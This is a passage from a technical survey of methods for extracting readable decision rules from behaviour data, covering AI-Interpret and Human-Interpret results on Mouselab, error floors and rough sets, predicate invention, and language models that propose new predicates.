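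That argument is weak when the aim is to find out what someone does. The main danger is that AI-Interpret makes failures harder to notice. If the language lacks a necessary predicate, Logical Program Policies usually returns nothing, so the researcher knows that something is wrong. AI-Interpret instead returns a clean rule with a lower support figure. Skirzyński and colleagues count this as a strength in their study of people, since even a very incomplete language is likely to yield approximate descriptions of some strategies. This is true and useful early in a project, but the algorithm keeps the subset of behaviour that is easiest to describe in the researcher's vocabulary, so the result will tend to reflect the concepts the researcher started with.

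One of the five strategies in the study of people shows how this can go wrong. It was to open all the end nodes, sibling by sibling, with no condition for stopping early. A very similar strategy that researchers had found by hand does have such a condition. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that AI-Interpret had probably removed the decisions that showed this condition, because the language couldn't describe them. The resulting rule describes a player who keeps paying to open nodes after the best prize is in view. It agreed with only 61% of the decisions in that group of players' rounds.

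The error remained despite repeated runs, because the strategy appeared in at least seven of ten, which was the threshold for keeping it. Rerunning the algorithm guards against chance results, but if the vocabulary can't describe a cluster, the algorithm will drop that cluster every time.

Dropped decisions can also distort counts. In the same study, AI-Interpret used 67% of the decisions it received, and Skirzyński and colleagues estimate that it disregarded up to about 30% of what people did. They still included the dropped decisions when calculating how common each strategy was. "Do not click" made up 22.6% of the data by this count, against 13.2% in the analysis by hand. Poor grouping of the players' rounds partly explains the difference, but a frequency that includes decisions the rule never described is hard to interpret in any case.

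The return condition doesn't protect against omissions that don't lower the score. If the customs officer in the earlier example waves through every parcel from one sender, and those parcels make up 2% of the record, the decisions fall below the 2.5% limit even if they form a perfect cluster of their own. AI-Interpret would ignore them before scoring anything. If the reward is the number of parcels handled correctly, a rule that leaves those decisions out might even earn slightly more than the officer does, although they could be what matters most to an auditor.

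The same goes for a trained network that someone wants to check before using it. A rule that covers the ordinary cases gives a useful overview, but it can't support the claim that the network never does something, because the algorithm is designed to leave out the decisions that would refute that claim. Raising α doesn't fix this, because a stricter demand on return can make AI-Interpret reject a formula and drop another cluster. The final rule may then play better but be based on fewer of the recorded decisions.

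### What to report about the dropped clusters

Anyone who publishes a partial description should report both its support and its return, because a rule that earns 98% of the optimal return may have been fitted to only 60% of the decisions. They should also report the finished rule's coverage of the full record, including the dropped decisions. If they give a frequency for the rule, the count should include only decisions that the rule permits.

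The dropped clusters should be described too, even if only roughly. In the parcel example, the rule "from abroad, without invoice" missed 15 of the officer's 60 inspections. Suppose 9 of the 15 were domestic parcels from a single town and the other 6 had nothing obvious in common. A second rule could cover the 9 if the language had a predicate for the town, while the 6 may be noise. Reporting only "25% of inspections not covered" would hide the pattern in the 9. Printing two or three typical decisions from each dropped cluster would be enough for a reader to notice the town.

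It also helps to state why each cluster was dropped. Most of this information is already available from AI-Interpret. A cluster below the 2.5% limit was too small to be considered. A cluster with no acceptable formula of its own probably needs a predicate that the language lacks. A cluster that has a good formula of its own, but was dropped because its score was low or the combined tree got too deep, can be added to the report with that formula. This requires no extra computation, since the algorithm already computed the formula in step 3 to rank the cluster.

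Some researchers describe each cluster separately from the start. Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*, group whole traces of an agent's behaviour by their frequent patterns of action. They then search for temporal-logic formulas, which can state the order of events, to explain the strategies in the different clusters. They don't have to drop a cluster because the formula for the others doesn't fit it. However, the reader gets several formulas instead of one, and has to trust that the clusters correspond to real differences in strategy.

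## Separating several strategies in the same data

AI-Interpret assumes that one policy produced the whole record. Records of people's behaviour usually contain several policies, because people differ and the same person may decide differently from one round to the next. A single rule can fit the combined data well and still misdescribe how each person decides.

Children's addition is a classic case. According to the "min model", a child who adds 3 and 6 starts from the larger number and counts on: 6, 7, 8, 9. The time taken should therefore increase linearly with the smaller number. The psychologist Siegler reports that this prediction held for groups and for individual children, in both Europe and North America, but that the model is wrong. In a 1987 study, Siegler recorded solution times and asked the children how they had found each answer. The times again fitted the model when averaged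 over all trials, but that average combined trials on which the children had used several different strategies.

An invented example shows how averaging can do this. Suppose a child either remembers the answer, which takes 1 second, or works it out in some other way that always takes 5 seconds. The child remembers 90% of the answers when the smaller number is 1, 80% when it is 2, and so on down to 50% when it is 5. The average time then rises from 1.4 to 3.0 seconds in steps of 0.4. A child who counted on at 0.4 seconds per number would produce the same straight line, but this child never counts on.

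### Why OR is not enough

A formula in disjunctive normal form can join two kinds of case by OR, but this doesn't keep two strategies separate, because the OR applies again at every click. Suppose one Mouselab player opens four end nodes without finding a 48, and another opens the three nodes next to the start and stops. The formula "a hidden end node or a hidden node next to the start" permits all seven clicks, but it describes a player who switches between the two kinds of node, which neither player did.

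If we again ignore the option of stopping, the joint formula allows nine clicks at the start, so it gives the first player's clicks a probability of 1/9 × 1/8 × 1/7 × 1/6 = 1/3,024 and the second player's 1/9 × 1/8 × 1/7 = 1/504. A *mixture* picks one of the two rules at random at the start of each round and keeps to it, which gives 1/2 × 1/360 = 1/720 for the first player and 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12 for the second. Together, the two rounds are about 176 times as probable under the mixture as under the joint formula.

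The data need to be sorted by round, not just by person, because people change strategies between rounds. When Jain and colleagues analysed the main Mouselab data by hand, the most common strategy was to search the end nodes for the best value. About 55% of people used it at some point, but they used it in only 63% of their rounds. People who made no clicks in some rounds did so in 48% of their rounds on average.

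Jain and colleagues arrived at the 79 strategies by reading the rounds one at a time. They added a new strategy when a sequence of clicks could not be an instance of one already on their list. They classified sequences with no apparent pattern as random clicking.

### Sorting rounds by computer

Skirzyński and colleagues tried to automate this work with an algorithm they call Human-Interpret. The full method has six steps:

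1. Sort the rounds into K groups and fit a statistical model to each group.
2. Let each model play the game, and record its decisions as demonstrations.
3. Run AI-Interpret on each model's demonstrations to get a formula.
4. Rewrite each formula as step-by-step instructions and translate them into English.
5. Do all this for every K from 1 to 20 and keep the set of strategies with the best score.
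6. Repeat the whole procedure ten times, and keep the strategies that appear in at least seven of the ten results.

The models in step 1 are *softmax* policies. Each one gives every possible action a number of points and turns the points into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp(w · f(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(w · f(s, a′))

Here f(s, a) is a list of 19 features, such as the node's depth or how many of its siblings are open, and w holds one weight per feature. If a policy has a weight of 3 on "is an end node" and 0 on everything else, then at the start of a round the probability of clicking each end node is about 0.159 and each inner node about 0.008, ignoring stopping. Unlike a logical rule, a softmax policy never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, so a single odd click can't rule the policy out.

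Expectation maximisation (EM) estimates which rounds belong together and what each policy's weights should be, alternating between the two because neither is known in advance. It starts with a guess at the weights, computes how probable each round is under each policy, and divides the round among the groups accordingly. Then it adjusts each policy's weights to fit its share of the rounds, and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving. For example, one group might follow the end-node policy above and another a policy with a weight of 3 on "is next to the start". If a round opens with a click on an end node, the first policy gets about 92% of it. If the next click is also on an end node, that share rises to more than 99%.

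Before generating demonstrations, the algorithm changes each policy so that it always takes the most probable action in each state, choosing with equal probability if several tie. This removes the slips and makes the behaviour easier to describe, but it also turns a slight preference into an absolute one. The algorithm then samples 128 demonstrations for each group, and the search for a formula uses only these artificial demonstrations, not the people's own clicks.

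Human-Interpret also treats each round independently. Jain and colleagues found that people were more likely to repeat a strategy than to switch to any particular other one. Their own program for labelling rounds uses this finding in a hidden Markov model, where the strategy stays fixed within a round and may change between rounds, with a bias towards repetition. The model can therefore use the clear rounds on either side of an ambiguous one to help label it. Skirzyński and colleagues suggest combining the two programs, using Human-Interpret to find the strategies and the older program to assign rounds to them.

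### From formulas to instructions

AI-Interpret produces formulas that test whether a click is permitted, so a reader has to think of clicks and check them one by one until one passes. Becker and colleagues wrote an algorithm, DNF2LTL, that turns such a formula into a procedure. The procedure is written in a version of *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators for order, such as NEXT, UNTIL and UNLESS, to the usual AND, OR and NOT. They also added a LOOP operator for going back to an earlier step.

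Take the player who opens the three nodes nearest the start and then clicks around without a pattern:

`(is_root and not(is_observed) and not(all_roots_observed)) or (all_roots_observed and not(is_observed))`

The algorithm splits the formula at the OR and checks which group is true at each step of the demonstrations. The first is true for three clicks and the second from then on, which settles the order. Next it looks for a predicate that is false throughout the first stage and becomes true when the second begins. Here that is `all_roots_observed`, so it becomes the UNTIL condition. If several predicates qualify, the algorithm picks the one that makes the demonstrations most probable. Finally it prunes conditions that the procedure no longer needs. In words, the result is:

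1. Click on unopened nodes next to the start until all three are open.
2. Stop, or click on some random nodes and then stop.

The instructions include a stopping condition, which the formula left to a convention. But if the demonstrations go through the groups in several different orders, the instructions can leave out some of those orders, because the algorithm writes a procedure for each order and returns only the most probable one.

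The English wording comes from a dictionary that has a phrase for each predicate and a template for each temporal operator. The dictionary for the study of people uses terms such as "unobserved leaves". With another dictionary, the rule for searching end nodes becomes advice to look up the prices of the most distant hotels on a road trip.

There is some evidence that procedures are easier to follow than flowcharts. Becker and colleagues took the long strategy for constant stakes and gave it to 21 people as a flowchart and to another 21 as a two-sentence procedure. To keep people from using their own strategies, they replaced the predicates with colours and hid the fact that the numbers were rewards. On average, 85% of clicks in the procedure group agreed with the strategy, compared with 69% in the flowchart group, and the procedure group took 21 seconds a round instead of 32. But a person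 wrote this procedure, so the experiment supports the format and not the algorithm's output.

### How many strategies?

More groups nearly always fit better, so the method needs a reason to stop adding them. Skirzyński and colleagues score each set of K strategies with the Bayesian information criterion. The likelihood of a round with T decisions is

P(round) = Σᵢ (1/K) × Πₜ [(1 − εᵢ) × followᵢ(aₜ | sₜ) + εᵢ × breakᵢ(aₜ | sₜ)]

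The bracket is the error model from before, with a separate error rate for each strategy. The product over decisions is inside the sum over strategies, so in the model a player picks one strategy and keeps it for the round. The factor 1/K makes all strategies equally common, which is a strange assumption because one strategy in the data turned out to be several times as common as another.

They also throw out any set in which some group has no description, because such a set is no use for understanding people. That seems reasonable, but it means that behaviour the language can't express can never have its own group marked "unknown", so its rounds have to go elsewhere.

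EM can give different groups each time it runs, so the last step is a vote among ten runs. To choose the vote threshold, Skirzyński and colleagues ran the algorithm 21 times and formed every possible set of ten results, about 350,000 in all. On 70% of these sets, a threshold of seven agreed best with the strategies found by hand. They then computed the method's scores on the other 30%.

This is a weak form of cross-validation because all the sets come from the same 21 runs on the same data, and two sets of ten share nearly five runs on average. The reported standard errors are close to zero, but they reflect only this reshuffling and don't show how well the method would do with new players.

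### The test against strategies found by hand

Across the 21 runs, the algorithm found 21 distinct strategies in the clicks of the 180 participants. Ten of them matched strategies from the manual analysis and served as the reference set of genuine strategies. The vote typically kept five strategies, four of them genuine, which gives a precision of 80% (4/5) and a recall of 40% (4/10), counted over strategies rather than decisions. The vote also correctly rejected ten of the eleven strategies that had no match, so the accuracy is 67% (14/21). The appendix marks eleven strategies as genuine instead of ten, which would lower the recall to 36% (4/11) and the accuracy to 62% (13/21).

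The 40% recall overstates the algorithm's performance because its denominator includes only strategies that the algorithm had found at least once. Jain and colleagues list ten strategies that people used in at least 2% of rounds, and only two of those are among the five in the output.

The precision is fragile for a different reason. The one false strategy was to open all the end nodes sibling by sibling, which is similar to a genuine strategy, opening all the end nodes in any order. If the judges had accepted the first as a variant of the second, the precision would have been 100%.

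Skirzyński and colleagues report three measures of fit for each strategy. *Formula–cluster fit* compares the description with the softmax model by averaging how often the description permits the model's actions and how often the model permits the description's. *Agreement* is the share of people's decisions in the group that the description permits. *Fit per operation* compares the average probability that the description gives to those decisions with the average it would give if everyone had followed it perfectly. For example, if the rule permits six clicks and three out of four people make one of them, the average is 3/4 × 1/6, or 1/8. If everyone had followed the rule, the average would be 1/6, so the fit is 0.75, leaving aside the error model.

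| Strategy | Share of rounds, automatic | Share of rounds, by hand | Formula–cluster fit | Agreement | Fit per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open end nodes until a 48 appears, sibling by sibling | 31.0% | 0.36% | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Make no clicks | 22.6% | 13.2% | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Open end nodes until a 48 appears, in any order | 16.7% | 36.6% | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Open all end nodes, sibling by sibling (false) | 6.3% | none | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
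| Click at random or stop | 4.3% | 1.2% | 0.53 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last row has perfect agreement because its rule permits everything, so no decision can break it. Whether a fit of 1.00 counts as a success therefore depends on what the rule forbids.

The best result is the separation of the two versions of the search for a 48. The frequencies in the first row differ by a factor of 86, and the error is probably in the manual analysis. Every player who goes sibling by sibling also follows the looser rule, so a person reading the clicks could easily assign both groups to the looser one. The stricter rule fits the clicks in its group significantly better than the strategies that the manual analysis had assigned to them. The difference is noticeable even in a single round. If a player opens two pairs of siblings in a row, the stricter rule makes the four clicks 15 times as probable as the looser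 rule does (1/24 against 1/360). But the stricter label may still include too many players, because someone who works from left to right also opens siblings together, and the language has no words for left and right.

### Four different figures for coverage

How much of people's behaviour do the five strategies describe? Skirzyński and colleagues give several figures that could pass for an answer.

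| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 81% | Rounds that the method assigned to one of the five strategies |
| 67% | Artificial decisions that AI-Interpret kept when fitting the formulas |
| 66% | Fit per operation, averaged over groups and weighted by their size |
| 51% | Behaviour that the manual analysis had assigned to the four genuine strategies |

The 81% is the sum of the automatic shares in the previous table. A round counts towards it no matter how badly the description fits, and the false strategy contributes 6 points. The 67% concerns the models' decisions, not people's. The 66% concerns people's clicks, but it is a ratio of probabilities, and including the random strategy raises it from 62%.

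Skirzyński and colleagues got the 51% by adding up the manual frequencies of the four genuine strategies. They call it a share of planning operations, although the frequencies are shares of rounds. Two strategies, searching for a 48 in any order and making no clicks, account for almost all of it. The figure depends only on which strategies appear in the output, so it would be the same if Human-Interpret had put the wrong rounds in every group.

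Most readers would want to know the share of people's decisions that agree with the description assigned to them, which none of these figures gives. Multiplying each strategy's automatic share by its agreement and adding the results gives a rough estimate of 60%, or 56% without the random strategy. The estimate is rough because some groups have more decisions per round than others.

The automatic descriptions also predict clicks less well than the manual ones. The average probability of a click was 0.31 under the automatic strategies and 0.43 under the manual ones, about three and four times as high, respectively, as under random clicking. Some of that gap is expected, since five automatic strategies are necessarily coarser than 79 manual ones.

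### A perfect description of the wrong thing

The formula "make no clicks" describes its cluster's model perfectly, so it has the highest possible formula–cluster fit. But it has the lowest fit to people, because the model summarises the rounds in that cluster poorly.

The rule for the "no clicks" group permits only stopping, and every round contains exactly one decision to stop. If the agreement of 0.46 means that 46% of the group's decisions were stops, people in the group made about 2.2 decisions per round, of which about 1.2 were clicks. The group seems to include people who clicked little as well as people who didn't click at all.

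Skirzyński and colleagues blame the clustering, which grouped behaviour too diverse for one softmax policy. The sharpening step probably made things worse. Suppose the fitted policy stops at the start with a probability of 0.28 and opens each of the twelve nodes with a probability of 0.06. Stopping is the most probable single action, so the sharpened policy always stops immediately, although the fitted policy clicks 72% of the time. AI-Interpret then receives demonstrations with no clicks and describes them without error. Checking the formula against the demonstrations can't detect the mistake, because it happened before they were generated.

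### One strategy missed and one invented

The output did not include the third most common strategy in the manual analysis, which is to stop after two second-highest values in a row (here, two 24s). About 18% of people used it at some point, and it accounts for about 6% of rounds. The language has no predicate for this pattern. The 19 features used for clustering also leave out the second-highest value, so adding the predicate alone might not have been enough.

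This failure would hardly show in the scores. If a player opens an end node, finds 24, opens another, finds 24 again and stops, the player has made three decisions, and the running rule permits the first two. If such rounds are assigned to the group that searches for a 48, they look like rounds by someone who follows the rule but gives up a little early, and they still count towards the 81%.

The limited language probably caused the invented strategy too. It couldn't describe the decisions that showed when people stopped, so AI-Interpret discarded them, and the resulting strategy passed the vote. Over all 21 runs, this strategy turned up in 18 groups. The four genuine strategies that passed the vote turned up in 20 or 21, and none of the other sixteen turned up in more than seven. The vote mostly separates common patterns from rare ones, so it can keep a systematic error. Fit per operation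 would have been a better warning, since the false strategy and "make no clicks" have by far the lowest values of the five strategies that passed.

### What the automation saved

The automatic analysis by Skirzyński and colleagues took 20 days, compared with 120 for the manual analysis, but it was slower per strategy. It took four days for each of its five strategies, while the manual analysis took about a day and a half for each of its 79. Automation is easier to justify for a second data set from the same game, because the language already exists and only about six days of work remain, mostly for computing and the rest for reading. An early version of the code ran for about 40 days, but Skirzyński and colleagues cut this to five by running jobs in parallel and storing intermediate results. They estimate that allowing up to 80 groups, enough to match the detail of the manual list, would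 take about four times as long.

The 20 days also exclude work from the 120 days that the method relied on. The manual list supplied the threshold of seven, and the authors used it to identify which of the five strategies was false. A researcher applying the method to a new task will not have such a list.

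## Finding out what the language cannot say, and extending it

Skirzyński and colleagues discovered that their language lacked a predicate for the second-highest reward only by comparing their results with a handmade list of strategies. A simpler check, which needs neither a list nor a search, is to look for situations that the language describes identically but that led to different decisions.

### Counting identical cases

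The value of a formula depends only on the values of its predicates. If two decisions have the same row of zeros and ones, every formula, however long, gives them the same value. Suppose ten parcels share a row, and the customs officer inspected seven and let three through. A rule must either select all ten for inspection and be wrong about three, or select none and be wrong about seven. Adding up the minority cases in every row gives the lowest number of errors any rule in the language can make on the record.

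The table sorts the 100 parcels from the earlier example by three predicates, assuming that all the domestic parcels were light.

| Parcels | Inspected | Let through | Unavoidable errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abroad, no invoice, heavy | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Abroad, no invoice, light | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| Abroad, invoice, heavy | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Abroad, invoice, light | 6 | 14 | 6 |
| Domestic, no invoice | 2 | 3 | 2 |
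| Domestic, invoice | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| All | 60 | 40 | 16 |

The error floor is 16, so no rule built from these predicates can agree with the officer on more than 84 parcels. The rule "from abroad, without invoice" makes 20 errors, and "from abroad, and either heavy or without an invoice" makes 16. Making fewer than 16 errors requires a new predicate.

Programs that search for provably optimal rules use this sum to discard partial rules that cannot beat the best one found so far. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) calls this bound the equivalent points bound, and *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019) applies it to trees.

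Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, use the floor to judge theories of human behaviour. Their measure of completeness is

completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − lowest possible error)

"Inspect everything" makes 40 errors, so the two-condition rule is (40 − 20)/(40 − 16), or 83%, complete. Cumulative prospect theory, a model of how people value gambles, was 95% complete, though its mean squared error of 67.38 is hard to interpret by itself. The best model tested of how people imitate random sequences was only 24% complete. A better formula with the same features would therefore add little to research on gambles but could add a lot to research on random sequences.

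When a record concerns choices among several actions, the limit applies to probabilities, because any policy written in the language must give equal probability to actions with the same row. Suppose a Mouselab player opens all six end nodes from left to right. A policy can pick out the sibling of the last opened node, so it can predict the second, fourth and sixth clicks with certainty. But the first, third and fifth clicks are choices among six, four and two identical nodes, so the highest probability a policy can give the whole sequence is 1/6 × 1/4 × 1/2, or 1/48. Adding a predicate for "furthest left" would raise this maximum to 1.

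### Rough sets

The computer scientist Zdzisław Pawlak built rough set theory on the same grouping in the 1980s. A *rough set* describes a set, such as the inspected parcels, using two sets that the available predicates can define. The *lower approximation* contains every row in which the officer inspected all the parcels, and the *upper approximation* contains every row in which the officer inspected at least one.

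In the table, the lower approximation is the first row, with 20 parcels, and the upper approximation is the first five rows, with 85. The 65 parcels between them form the *boundary*, where the predicates don't determine the decision. A rule that is never wrong when it applies can therefore cover at most 20 of the 60 inspections. A rule that covers all 60 must apply to at least 85 parcels, so its precision is at most 60/85, or 0.71.

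Rough sets are much more sensitive to exceptions than the error floor is. If the officer had let one of the 20 heavy parcels in the first row through, the lower approximation would be empty, but the floor would rise only from 16 to 17. Later versions of the theory reduce this sensitivity with two thresholds. For example, a researcher might accept rows with at least 80% inspections, reject those with at most 20% and defer judgement on the rest. That accepts 50 parcels, rejects 15 and defers 35. The deferred parcels are a good place to start looking for a missing predicate.

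### Why a decision goes undescribed

A formula can fail to describe a decision for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Cause | Error floor | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Missing predicate | High | The same full situation leads to the same decision each time |
| Randomness | High | Decisions vary even when the full situation is the same |
| Limit on formula size | Low | A longer formula makes fewer errors on new cases |
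| Failed search | Low | A better formula of the permitted size exists |

A missing predicate and randomness both produce rows with mixed decisions, so a high floor alone doesn't show which is the cause. Repeating a situation can distinguish them. Suppose the officer sees each of the ten parcels in the 7–3 row again a month later. If the officer follows a rule the language can't express, the two decisions on each parcel should match. If the officer inspects at random with a probability of 0.7, they will match only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The officer may remember some parcels, however, which would make the decisions look more consistent than they are.

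Some behaviour is close to random. In *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017), people made up sequences of coin flips. The lowest achievable error in predicting the next flip was 0.2439, barely better than the 0.25 from always predicting a 50% chance of heads.

If the floor is low but the best formula still makes many errors, the predicates contain enough information, and either the size limit excludes better formulas or the search fails to find them. Raising the size limit tests the first possibility, provided the researcher counts errors on new cases. To test the search, the researcher can keep the recorded situations but replace the decisions with those of a known formula within the size limit. If the search can't recover that formula, it probably can't find a similar one in the real data either.

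Mixed data can look like a missing predicate. If two officers follow different rules, their combined record will have mixed rows even if the language can express both rules. Skirzyński and colleagues faced this problem with the decisions that AI-Interpret rejected, because their language could not describe some of them and others were badly clustered. Adding a column for the officer, or for the cluster, would help tell the two explanations apart.

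The test is uninformative when every case has its own row. Three predicates allow eight different rows, and ten allow 1,024. If we set the values of ten predicates by coin flip for each of the ten parcels in the 7–3 row, the parcels would all have different rows about 96% of the time. The floor would then be zero, although coin flips contain no information about the officer's reasons. A vocabulary of 14,206 predicates can easily have the same effect, so a floor of zero is informative only if many decisions share rows.

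Fudenberg and colleagues guarded against this by building the table from nine-tenths of the data and scoring it on the remaining tenth, repeating this for each tenth. They also compared the table with an average of many decision trees, which can predict without exact matches. The table did slightly better in all three applications, which suggests that the data had enough repeated cases. With a large vocabulary, it is probably best to run the test on a few dozen basic predicates and to report how many decisions share a row with at least one other.

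### Explaining with someone else's vocabulary

The gap may also be in the vocabulary of the person who wants an explanation. Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, built a system that explains an agent's plan in concepts the user supplies. When the user proposes a different plan, the system explains why that plan would fail or cost more. Each concept has a classifier that detects whether the concept is true in a given state.

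One of their examples comes from Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has to jump over a skull. The user asks why the player can't just walk left. To find the condition that this move lacks, the system

1. lists every concept that is false in the state where the move fails, such as "no skull on the left", "on a ladder" and "holding the key";
2. samples nearby states in which the same move works;
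3. removes any concept that is false in one of those states;
4. offers a surviving concept as the explanation, or reports that the vocabulary is incomplete if none survives.

If a player who has no key and isn't on a ladder successfully moves left once, that removes the last two concepts from the list. If the user had supplied no concept for the skull, the list would now be empty.

The list can also end up empty when the vocabulary is sufficient. If a move requires A or B, states where only A holds rule out B, and states where only B holds rule out A, even though the vocabulary contains both. An empty list therefore shows that no single concept in the vocabulary is always required, but a formula combining concepts may still work.

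A concept may survive by coincidence, especially if it is common. If a concept is true in 90% of all states, finding it in one state where the move works raises the odds that the move requires it by a factor of only 1.1. For a concept true in 20% of states, the factor is 5. Sreedharan and colleagues compute such probabilities to decide how much to trust an explanation. Their system found the correct condition in every test, but for one very common concept it assigned a probability of only 0.51.

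The explanations also helped people. In a version of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 23 participants who received concept-based explanations after a failed move finished in 44 seconds on average, compared with 134 seconds for 25 participants who saw highlighted regions of the image instead. But the vocabulary in these experiments contained the right concept, so the results provide little evidence about how well an empty list works as a warning.

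### Building new predicates from old ones

Inductive logic programming is the branch of machine learning that learns logical rules from examples and background facts. Researchers in the field have long tried to build systems that extend their own vocabulary, which they call *predicate invention*. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020) lists the main open questions as when to invent a predicate, how to do it and how to judge the result.

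*Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2021) illustrates the idea with family relations. Given only `mother` and `father`, a learner needs four rules to define a grandparent, one for each combination such as "mother of the father". If it can invent a predicate meaning "mother or father", it needs only one rule for grandparents and two for the new predicate. The number of *literals*, the single statements that make up the rules, falls from 12 to 7.

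Their program POPPI extends Popper, the rule learner described earlier, with this ability. It generates a set of rules that may include undefined symbols along with definitions for them, tests the set on the examples, and uses each failure to exclude other sets that must fail for the same reason. In one experiment, the task was to learn a plan to move a robot 16 squares to the right, using only a predicate for moving one square. Without invention, the plan is a single rule of 17 literals, but the experiment allowed at most five conditions per rule. POPPI can define a new predicate for four moves and use it four times, for a total of 10 literals.

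Inventing predicates in this way helps with the limit on formula size but can't lower the error floor. The new predicate for "mother or father" has the same value in any two cases that agree on `mother` and `father`, so it can't separate them. To lower the floor, a new predicate has to use information in the recorded state that the existing columns leave out, such as the sender of a parcel. If the officer acted on a phone call that nobody recorded, no new predicate will help, and the researcher has to record more.

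*Library learning* extends a language across many tasks. *DreamCoder* (2020) describes a system that alternates between a waking phase and two sleep phases. While awake, it searches for programs that solve a set of tasks, using a neural network to guide which components it tries. In one sleep phase, it looks for pieces that the successful programs have in common and adds them to the language as new components. In the other, it trains the network on programs sampled from the enlarged language. Because the new components make programs shorter, each round can find programs that would have been too long for the previous one. The tasks included list processing, drawing and physical laws.

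Adding a new component to the language saves bits only if it is reused enough. Each predicate in the Mouselab language takes 14.8 bits, so the phrase `is_leaf and not(is_observed)` takes 29.6 bits each time it appears, or 148 bits if five strategies contain it. Defining the phrase once as a new predicate and then naming that predicate five times takes 103.6 bits. With two uses the totals are equal, and with one use the definition increases the total. Library learning therefore works best on a collection of related strategies and would help little with a single short rule.

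### Asking a language model for the missing predicate

Since 2025, several groups have used language models to propose predicates from cases that the existing vocabulary can't explain. The proposed predicates can reflect general knowledge as well as the data, and they have readable names.

*ADVENT* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a check for missing vocabulary. It picks a few positive examples and tries to find a rule for each that also covers other positives. If every rule it finds fits only its own example, it prompts a language model for new predicates. The model receives five positive and two negative examples and writes definitions in the logic programming language Prolog. Prolog then runs each definition on further examples and returns the results, separated into positives and negatives, for up to three rounds.

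They tested it on nine poker hands, such as a straight or a flush. To keep the models from relying on prior knowledge of poker, they presented each hand as a train and each card as a carriage. With cards in no fixed order, the rule learner alone found none of the nine concepts. Averaged over seven models, the success rate was 58% with predicates from a single request to a language model, 73% when the models criticised their own proposals, and 80% when Prolog checked them. In one case, a model first proposed a shared suit as the sign of a pair. Prolog's output showed that this was also true of negative examples, and the model then correctly proposed a shared rank.

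The resulting rule, `one_pair :- has_duplicate_rank`, is also true of two pairs and a full house, so "at least a pair" would be a more accurate name. The rule counts as correct because Yu and colleagues drew the negative examples for each concept only from lower-ranked hands, so the data for "one pair" contained no better hands.

*SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of contrasting cases to trigger the search for a new predicate. A robot tries out its skills, such as stacking one object on another. If the current predicates can't separate a successful attempt from a failed one, the system shows both to a model that can interpret images and asks for a predicate that tells them apart. This is close to running the test for identical rows while the data come in. The system adds the new predicate to the vocabulary only if the predicate scores well on all the attempts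 so far.

In a simulated kitchen, the robot could then plan solutions to 74% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones. When the model instead looked at all the images and proposed predicates in batches, the robot solved only 23.3% and 1.7%, so the choice of cases made a large difference. With an expert's hand-written predicates and rules, the robot solved 81% and 58.1%. *UniPred*, the system in *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025), adds another check. The language model has to suggest how actions change each new predicate, and training a classifier on those suggestions shows how well they fit the data.

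Neither trigger works well for people, whose choices may vary randomly between identical situations. Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025), in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, therefore compare a readable model with Centaur, a large model trained on data from many psychology experiments. If Centaur predicts a choice much better than the readable model does, the choice was predictable and the readable model is missing something. A language model receives these cases and revises the readable model. If Centaur also fails, the choice may be random, or it may depend on something Centaur hasn't learned.

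Binz and colleagues had participants choose between two products that four experts of differing reliability had rated. They scored the models with the Akaike information criterion, which is related to BIC and is also better when lower. After five revisions, the readable models averaged 80.72 and the best scored 71.73, compared with 72.5 for Centaur. Several revised models added an adjustable extra weight for the most reliable expert.

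With their way of selecting cases, luck can make random choices look predictable. Suppose people choose at random on some trials, and the readable model correctly gives each option a probability of 0.5. If Centaur gives one option 0.6, its log-likelihood is higher by ln(0.6/0.5), or 0.18, whenever a person happens to choose that option. This exceeds the threshold of 0.05, so about half of these trials would count as unexplained. Comparing the average fit over groups of similar trials would avoid this, since Centaur would fit worse as often as it fit better.

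### What a larger vocabulary costs

Every new predicate is another chance to fit the record by luck. *Scalable Rule Lists Learning with Sampling* (2024) gives an upper bound on how flexible a list of rules can be. For k rules with at most z conditions each and d available features, the bound is proportional to

k × z × log(d/z)

With three conditions per rule, going from 41 to 14,206 predicates multiplies this by about 3.2, and the number of decisions needed for the same statistical guarantee grows by roughly the same factor. That is a fairly modest increase for such a large vocabulary, but the calculation assumes that someone fixes the vocabulary before looking at the data.

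Predicates written to explain particular cases don't meet that assumption. In the row with seven inspected parcels and three others, a random predicate has a 1 in 512 chance of separating the two groups perfectly, counting both the predicate and its negation. If a language model proposes 100 unrelated predicates, the chance that at least one separates the groups perfectly is about 18%, and with 1,000 it is about 86%. A researcher should therefore count all proposals, including the rejected ones, and test the best one on new parcels.

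A new predicate can also just rename the behaviour. For example, `is_what_this_player_clicks` would bring the error floor down to zero and explain nothing. `has_duplicate_rank` is harder to judge. The poker rule above uses it as a single condition, but its definition has five: a first card, a second card, a check that they are different cards, and the rank of each. A fair count of the rule's length includes all five. The predicate is still good, because anyone can apply it to a new hand without knowing the label. A logic program can check such a definition for consistency, but *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that this can't establish that the predicate matches a real regularity in nature.

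Larger vocabularies also slow the search and can make it less likely to succeed. *Theory reconstruction* (2016) notes that some older methods produce too many predicates, many of them useless. When Cropper and Morel gave POPPI list-processing puzzles that don't require invention, the time to learn a rule for finding duplicates rose from 48 seconds to 91. In the poker experiments, access to predicates from earlier tasks raised the success rate for a straight flush by 31 percentage points, but lowered it by 9 for a plain flush, which needs only a shared suit. Skirzyński and colleagues propose improving their language in rounds, adding predicates and comparing the output with the manual analysis each time, but say their method would first have to run faster.

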